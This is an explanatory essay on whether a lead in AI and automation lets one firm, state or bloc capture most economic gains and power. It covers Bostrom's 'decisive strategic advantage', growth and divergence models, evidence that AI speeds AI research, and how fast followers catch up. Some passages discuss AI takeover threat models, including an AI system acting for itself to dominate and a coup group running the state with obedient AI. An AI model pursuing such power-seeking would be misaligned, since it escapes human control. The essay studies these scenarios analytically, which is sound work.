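# Whether a Lead in Automation Lets a Few Actors Capture the Gains from Divided Rivals

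## What exactly is claimed?

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people would otherwise do. Most automation so far has covered particular tasks, such as spinning thread or adding up accounts. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to writing, programming and parts of scientific research. The largest AI companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can do.

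Few places have the means to build such systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, reports that between 2013 and 2024 private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union. Some writers conclude that whoever leads in AI could take most of the economic gains from it, and then most of the political power, especially if the others fail to act together. Others expect AI to spread far beyond its first makers and make its users richer, as electricity and the computer did.

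People disagree partly because the claim is a series of smaller claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

### Who might lead, and what they might keep

A capability lead is how much more one actor's technology can do than its rivals', or how much more cheaply it can do the same things. The actor may be a firm, a state, a bloc of states, or an AI system pursuing its own aims, and each has a different weakness.

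Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) covers the first three. A single company can refuse any sale that would help its rivals, but it starts small. Even $1 trillion of factories and machines would be small compared with a world stock that Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. A country starts with far more, but its companies compete with one another to sell abroad, and their sales spread the technology. A bloc can be larger still, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, but its members have reason to distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and the partners may foresee this.

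An AI system acting for itself would need its copies to act together. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the copies of one AI might together outperform all of humanity without forming a single power, because different people would be directing them toward different goals.

Capture is the share of the gains from a technology that an actor keeps. An actor with a large lead can still capture little. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI systems instruct German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories. If a single American company sells this service, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several companies compete to sell it, the German firms may keep most of the gain instead.

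The remaining term, fragmentation, means that rivals cannot act together because they compete, distrust one another, or face a stronger party that can deal with them one at a time.

### Relative and absolute loss

Suppose two economies each produce 100, and one gains a large lead in automation. The leader's output rises to 300, while its rival's could either rise to 110 or fall to 80.

If the rival's output rises to 110, a tenth more than before, its share of the total still falls from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. This is a relative loss, a smaller share of a larger total. If its output falls to 80, a fifth less than before, its share falls to 21 per cent. This is an absolute loss, and the leader gains at the rival's absolute expense only in this case. An economy can shrink in this way because its exports no longer find buyers, without anyone seizing anything or the leader breaking the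 law.

Warnings about AI can concern absolute or relative loss. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, seems to have absolute loss in mind when he calls the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for what he fears. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the gap between a leader and a follower, but not their absolute growth. The follower could therefore grow richer every year even where his results show a hundredfold gap.

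A relative loss can still matter a great deal for power. If the leader spends 5 per cent of its output of 300 on its armed forces, it spends 15. To match that, the rival would have to spend nearly 14 per cent of its output of 110, up from 5 per cent before.

### Five steps that can each fail

For a capability lead to end with a few actors holding most of the wealth and power, five things have to happen.

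1. The lead lasts or grows. Diffusion works against this: a technology spreads from its first users to others by trade, imitation, leaks or theft. In the historical cases that Bostrom looked at, the leading project was ahead of the next by a few months to a few years.
2. The lead becomes income. A better system earns little until firms have reorganised their work around it, which can take a long time. The Council of Economic Advisers trace much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to technology investments of the 1970s and 1980s.
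3. The leader keeps that income. Competing sellers can end up handing it to their customers, as in the case of the German factories.
4. Income becomes power over others. Sytsma separates the economic capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so, and a very rich firm still answers to a government that can tax it, break it up or take it over.
5. Rivals do not combine in time. In Davidson's simplest case, a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the other three-quarters as long as they trade with one another.

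The claim requires all five steps to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. The full sequence is likelier than this calculation suggests, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Income from an early lead can pay for the chips and data centres that extend it, while competition among AI companies both lowers their profits and spreads their technology.

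The income step also depends heavily on how much work AI can do. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise economic output, most of them over ten years, ranging from about 1 to 45 per cent. All of them assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. Even the highest would raise an economy of 100 to only about 145. To reach 300 within a decade, the leader needs something closer to the case that the economist Robin Hanson modelled in 2001, in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45 per cent a year, tripling in about three years. The dramatic version of the claim therefore assumes AGI, or something near it, and the Council's paper mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis.

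### From world domination to economic advantage

Bostrom gave the debate its central term, "decisive strategic advantage", in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that an actor has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. The answer depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, meaning the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly behind may be far inferior when the leader finishes.

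This is a high bar, and it changes over time. The EA Forum's short encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Ruling the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the claim in a guest note to Katja Grace's guide. He argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. That is equivalent to a budget of 10 trillion dollars, which Christiano added in the discussion would still be a modest fraction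 of world output. If the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be effectively smaller than the world's militaries.

One reader objected that an actor able to overpower the armies doesn't need to outproduce the whole economy and could also steal. Christiano thought governments were more likely to take a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

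The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later summarized this position as a rule, which he attributed to Grace and Christiano, that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. Under this rule, the actor must either start out as big as China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Christiano's own view was less strict. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he thought such a change unlikely.

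*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) challenged the rule with the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. In these conquests, small forces with a modest edge in technology and diplomacy beat far larger societies, partly by recruiting local allies. Kokotajlo cautioned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, but he found them suggestive.

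The rule that a leader must outmatch the rest of the world combined is too strict if the rest of the world doesn't combine. The leader then has to outmatch only the largest coalition that actually forms, which may be far smaller. Suppose the leader from the earlier example, at 300, faces four followers of 110 each. Any three of them together outweigh it, but no two do.

Since then the argument has shifted towards economics and states. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and treats the United States and China as the contenders. Forethought's 2025 essay examines whether a country could reach Bostrom's position through growth alone, without attacking anyone, and its answer depends mainly on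 diffusion. A year later Sytsma proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which economic feedback widens a lead until followers cannot restore the balance. He contrasts it with a first-mover advantage, which comes from being early and fades unless something sustains it.

The US Council of Economic Advisers also took up the question in a January 2026 paper, which considered whether AI might cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the way industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. The Council describes American dominance in AI as a goal of the administration, and presents Pax Silica, a partnership of the United States and its allies on AI supply chains, as one of the means. A wider gap is therefore partly an aim of the leading country's policy.

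### Why many expect the gains to spread

There are good reasons to expect something milder. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarizes and argues against the view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. On this view, any front-runner will have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and coalitions will form to hold it in check. Within months of writing the post, Kokotajlo had decided that one of his key arguments was flawed.

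Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that whether power stays divided depends on the speed of AI takeoff. They expected it to stay divided among many actors after a slow takeoff, because commercial developers would probably license out copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up.

The mechanism is ordinary commerce. As Christiano noted, a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so a small group that has one will usually sell or lease it to everyone else. Katja Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might have thought it a promising tool for seizing power because it speeds up all further learning, but would probably still have done better to share it.

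The historical record gives this view considerable support. Steam power, electricity, computers and the internet all eventually raised employment and earnings, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, and over the past 25 years many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones. The Council allows that AI could be an exception, for instance if it comes to work as independently as people do. In the Council's own starting point, the Great Divergence, the countries that adopted a new technology early pulled away from the others. The record is strong evidence that useful technology eventually spreads, but this can take several generations, and there is much weaker evidence about what a leader can do with the technology in the meantime.

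Christiano concluded in 2014 that anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage has to explain what makes AI an unusual technology. The main possible explanation he found in Bostrom's book was an abrupt jump in productivity. The economic work of 2025 and 2026 adds another possibility, a lead that generates the resources to extend itself and so keeps growing without a sudden jump.

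## Can a temporary lead grow instead of fading?

Economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep their relative sizes. If one economy produces twice as much as another and both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still produce twice as much after a hundred years. In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy became larger. The leader would then grow faster than its rivals, and its relative lead would keep widening.

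### Growth that speeds up with size

Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. AGI combined with capable robots would remove this limit. The country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, then spend what they produce on more chips and robots.

Reinvestment alone would make growth fast but steady. If the larger workforce also did more research, each generation of machines would be more productive than the last, and growth would become superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would rise over time. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, so even this first step is controversial.

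He illustrates the argument with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. With k at 0.01, two economies that start with outputs of 2 and 1 develop as follows.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
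|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

At the start, the larger economy grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. By year 49, the larger is growing at 100 per cent a year and the smaller at about 2 per cent. In year 50, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. No real economy can reach that, so the equation can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

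The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years behind. That lag stays fixed while the gap in size grows. Davidson uses this to work out how fast growth would have to become for the leader to dominate. If the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger and both grow by 3 per cent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the follower's, or more than 99 per cent of the two combined. Davidson finds it plausible that the most advanced technology possible would let an economy double in weeks.

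This kind of lead can also disappear. If the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, a follower on the same path catches up 14 years later.

### Why half of world output matters

The calculation so far treats each country as a closed economy. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading group determines how fast its members grow, which is why the country described earlier, with a quarter of world output, cannot outgrow the other three-quarters. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He also doubts that the United States could bargain its way from a quarter to a half, because it would fall behind if the talks failed.

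A lead in AI might first lift a country above half of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If that ratio grew eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce 72 per cent of the total. The same calculation would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92 per cent of world output to others.

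No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chip production depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would do serious economic damage, but he thinks a leader might go ahead anyway. If the break cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had more than half of world output before would still have more than half afterwards. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. If output doubles every year, the leader may think lasting dominance is worth a temporary loss.

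This reply depends on the break hurting everyone about equally. Suppose the leader produces 55 per cent of world output and everyone else produces 45. If the leader's output falls to a quarter of its former level and everyone else's falls to a third, the leader then has about 48 per cent of the total and can no longer outgrow the others. A leader in AI that relied on foreign chip machinery might well be in this position.

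Davidson sees diffusion as the main obstacle. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had taken power in a coup might also try, because it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block sales abroad.

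### Space resources and the single company

Davidson describes a second route to dominance, which is to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have an enormous advantage over countries confined to the planet.

It is unclear whether a country could claim a larger share of these resources than its share of the world economy, and its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. If a country with 60 per cent of world output claims 60 per cent of the solar system, its relative position doesn't change. But even a proportional claim could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that temporarily had 90 per cent of world output could claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them after its rivals caught up in technology. This route therefore works best for an actor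 that has already pulled far ahead by other means.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable AI available. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, and then defend it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. AI would eventually do nearly all of the world's thinking work, so the monopolist would control that work.

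The company would still have to build factories, machines and robots before a competitor caught up. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If that capital can reproduce itself once a month, it doubles nine times and reaches $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that it would be about one year just after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion grows to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that the right starting point is the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. The technology would be better by then, which makes monthly doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely. The company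 would have to hold off a government with strong security reasons to intervene. It would also work faster with the machines and know-how of existing manufacturers, who could demand a large share of the gains in return.

### Two blocs and three gaps

Davidson's argument requires the whole economy to grow at an accelerating rate. Sytsma examines a different possibility, in which one bloc has a head start in AI over another but loses it after a few months or years. He works out whether the gap between them then closes or widens.

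His model tracks three gaps. The technology gap (Δx) is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap (Δz) is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap (Δh) is how much more capacity the leader has in chips, data centres and electricity. Each is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs, so zero means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The three gaps change over time as follows:

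Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the temporary head start. The λ terms describe how a gap changes by itself. If λx is −0.14, for instance, diffusion and imitation halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader make still better AI, so the technology gap widens by itself.

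The other terms link the gaps to one another. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns more about how to improve it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). A shortage of hardware limits how much AI a bloc can deploy (τ). A richer bloc can afford to build more hardware, so the income gap between the blocs (Δy) affects the hardware gap (μ). When investment responds quickly, the ratio of the two blocs' incomes equals the technology ratio multiplied by the deployment ratio.

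An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress enough for progress to accelerate itself, corresponds here to a positive λx. Sytsma shows that a lead can also widen when λx is negative, so that the technology gap would fade if nothing else acted on it. One way is what he calls the development flywheel, in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. When hardware is plentiful, the lead widens if

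βρ > λx·λz

The left side measures how strongly use and improvement reinforce each other, and the right side measures how strongly other forces close the gaps. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows.

In the first case, a leader whose head start has left it 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment is only about 1 per cent ahead in each after 20 years. In the second, it has about twice the follower's level in each and about four times the follower's income, provided that hardware never runs short.

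If hardware does run short, a different loop matters. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from this, and earns more. The lead then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With λx and λh both at −0.2, the outcome depends heavily on μ, how much of its income the bloc turns into hardware. Sytsma's highest value for μ is 0.1, which corresponds to an additional 10 per cent of national output a year, an effort on the scale of a wartime mobilisation. At that value, the lead widens if β is above 0.2. His lowest value is 0.003, based on spending on cloud computing in late 2025. β would then have to exceed 13 for the lead to widen, but Sytsma only considers values from 0 to 1.

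Spending could rise to a level between these extremes. Sytsma cites a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner that AI investment could approach $1 trillion a year by 2027. That would be about 4 per cent of output for a country that produces a quarter of the world's total, and a β above 0.8 would then be enough for the hardware loop. The loop is therefore possible without an intelligence explosion, but it needs either very heavy investment or very strong learning from use.

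### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He varied the length of the head start from 3 to 24 months and let investment respond quickly or slowly.

The gaps closed in about 20 per cent of the runs. In another 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. For two blocs that start out equal, that requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, the gaps widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

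A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year head start. The share of runs in which the gaps closed stayed near 20 per cent whatever the length of the head start. In this model, whether the lead lasts depends on the feedback loops.

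Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. Another 80 resulted from the hardware loop and only 2 from the development flywheel. The flywheel was rare partly because a bloc that quickly expands its use of AI soon runs out of hardware. In Sytsma's results, the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

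### Can the follower still stop it?

Sytsma then tested what a follower could achieve if it acted once the leader's income was five times its own. He modelled two kinds of policy:

- "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and limits its ability to turn income into new hardware.
- "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

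The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
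| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several parts of the loop at once, but it does little against self-reinforcing technology. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology where the hundredfold gap still occurred, even the strong version of denial delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average.

Part of this difference comes from how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50, so in most of these runs the technology gap stays self-reinforcing after the policy begins. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more would do better. The last column is also based on only about 80 runs.

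Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the cases with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial works about 25 per cent of the time if it begins early and much less often if it begins later. It fits the other cases less well, because strong denial there is about equally effective across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate.

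The tests also assume that the follower can carry out these policies. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have to restrict the leader's supply of chips and equipment. This is realistic only if the follower controls something the leader cannot easily replace.

### What the results depend on

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and 62.5 per cent of that range is above zero, so most of the runs assumed from the start that the technology gap would reinforce itself. The simulation therefore does not show a 50 per cent chance of extreme dominance. Sytsma presents the results as a way to explore possibilities and warns against treating them as forecasts.

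About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, only 82 did, or about 5.5 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the technology gap will reinforce itself, but keeps all of Sytsma's other ranges, would expect about 13 per cent of runs to reach a hundredfold gap instead of 50.

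A positive λx is also a stronger assumption than it may appear. Because Δx is a logarithm, a positive λx makes the ratio between the two technologies grow at an increasing percentage rate. If λx is 0.25, a 10 per cent lead becomes more than a millionfold lead within 20 years, even if the other terms are zero. Sytsma says in a note that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but remain finite instead of growing forever.

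He based the upper limit of 0.50 on estimates of how much faster AI software would improve if AI did the research. He used a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after diffusion. Both fractions are rough guesses, and reducing either would lower the limit in proportion.

Another problem with this step is that the calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, while λx multiplies an existing gap. A fixed speed advantage would widen the ratio by the same percentage every year, without the acceleration that a positive λx brings. This makes little difference at the top of Sytsma's range, where a fixed advantage would still produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years if nothing eroded it. But with a fixed advantage of 0.1 a year, the leader's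 technology would be only about seven times as good after 20 years.

In the model, AI is also a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from adding more AI. Sytsma works out a version without this assumption, in which a lead in deployment adds less to income and the feedback loops are weaker while people still do much of the work. Lasting divergence is still possible, but it would probably come later.

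Sytsma's model leaves out some of the most important features of the claim. Its two blocs don't trade goods with each other, although trade is central to Davidson's argument. The income gap compares output per person, so at a hundredfold gap, a follower with ten times the leader's population would still have a tenth of the leader's total output. The model also has only one follower, so it cannot show whether several divided followers would do worse than one united follower of the same total size.

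### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Most of the extreme outcomes depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. It therefore matters a great deal whether this is already happening.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote code themselves in the company's early years, later used chatbots for short pieces of code, and now use AI agents that write entire files. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports the company's figures that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.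 In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much.

Anthropic cautions that these figures probably overstate the real gain, since more code isn't necessarily better. The company also had AI agents work on an open research problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work, although people had chosen the problem.

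METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. It stresses that this share is uncertain, but it is confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster.

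This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, though outsiders cannot check the confidential data. The effect is much smaller than the increase in code. Engineers merged eight times as much code and felt about four times as productive, while the models improved less than twice as fast. The periods and measures differ, but some gap is to be expected because research also depends on experiments, computing power and good judgment about what to try. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of model training entirely by itself.

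A smaller test suggests one reason for this. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and its contributors have made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving a version that people had already heavily optimised, but according to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent of improvement, mostly because they spent so much time on ideas that failed.

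*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is very useful while there is fruit on the low branches and much less useful afterwards. If AI research works like this, each better generation of agents brings a burst of progress, and the next burst must wait for agents that can reach higher.

Progress can also become faster without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists explain that they want to know whether the rapid progress of the past five years is likely to speed up further. For each of their models, the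 economists derive a condition for acceleration that depends on how strongly progress responds to additional research and computing, whereas some writers assume that progress must accelerate once AI does all of the research.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs. A 10 per cent improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 12.5 per cent. The loop helps, but it dies out unless people keep adding researchers and chips. Naam says better data could change his estimate, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

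METR and Naam can both be right, because AI may have nearly doubled the pace of progress while the loop is still too weak to keep accelerating without more chips and people. But none of this evidence shows that λx is positive. METR compared one company's progress with its own past, whereas λx concerns the gap between a leader and its rivals. If all the leading companies use AI in their research and speed up together, the leader may stay the same number of months ahead.

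Even then, faster progress can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time, as long as the follower doesn't also become faster at copying. Suppose a follower is six months behind on the same path. If the performance of AI doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, they are four times as good.

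## How quickly do rivals catch up?

A follower in AI can catch up by several routes. Sytsma's model combines them all in one number, the rate at which diffusion closes the technology gap. But some routes give the follower an idea and others give it a finished AI model, and none gives it the leader's chips.

### What spreads and what stays behind

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still lacks |
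|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The idea, and the knowledge that it works | Chips, data and months of its own experiments |
| Staff moves | Experience of what works and what fails | Chips and data to apply it |
| Training on another model's outputs | Part of that model's skill, at much lower cost | The ability to go beyond that model |
| Theft of a model's parameters | The finished model | Chips to run it, and the know-how to build the next one |
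| Open-weight release | The finished model, legally and permanently | Chips to run it, and the know-how to build the next one |
| Purchased access | Immediate use of the model | Control, since the seller can cut it off |

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether these routes can make up for a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Ho points out that a route narrows this kind of gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

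Methods can spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, several companies built their own reasoning models within months. But leaders also learn from what followers publish, and a company that understood a new method on the day it came out might still need three months for a new training run, while the leader moved further ahead.

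Researchers also move in both directions between the leaders and their rivals, and the leaders pay more. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Distillation probably helps followers most. The follower asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, which is not much data by the standards of the field. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Ho reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way.

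A distilled model loses much of the original's performance if it is small. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent. On a science test, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 per cent.

Ho's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. If it cut the compute fourfold, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the stronger claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation can explain part of that progress, but a follower probably still needs large-scale trial-and-error training to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. The leader can also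 restrict distillation by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers.

Open-weight release currently spreads technology mostly from the followers to everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that most Chinese developers publish their best models, while the leading American companies generally sell access and keep the parameters private. The House committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely.

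### How far behind are the followers?

The best closed models are mostly American and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between closed and open models roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability.

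This is a lenient test, because an open model counts as having caught up if it has at least a 5 per cent chance of being better than the closed one. When the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

The result also depends on what the test measures. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A third comparison, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), used a public index of general ability.

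| Test | Source | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of general ability | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests combined | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag was longest on the simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the lag on these networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

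AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. It warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the newest closed models. The best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

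Some newer estimates of the lag are shorter. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a brief Japanese news summary, describes a tracker by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka that runs to December 2026. Most open models on it were two to six months behind closed models when they came out. The newest leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier.

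All these lags measure how long an open model took to match an earlier closed model, so they cannot show how long open models will take to reach today's best closed models.

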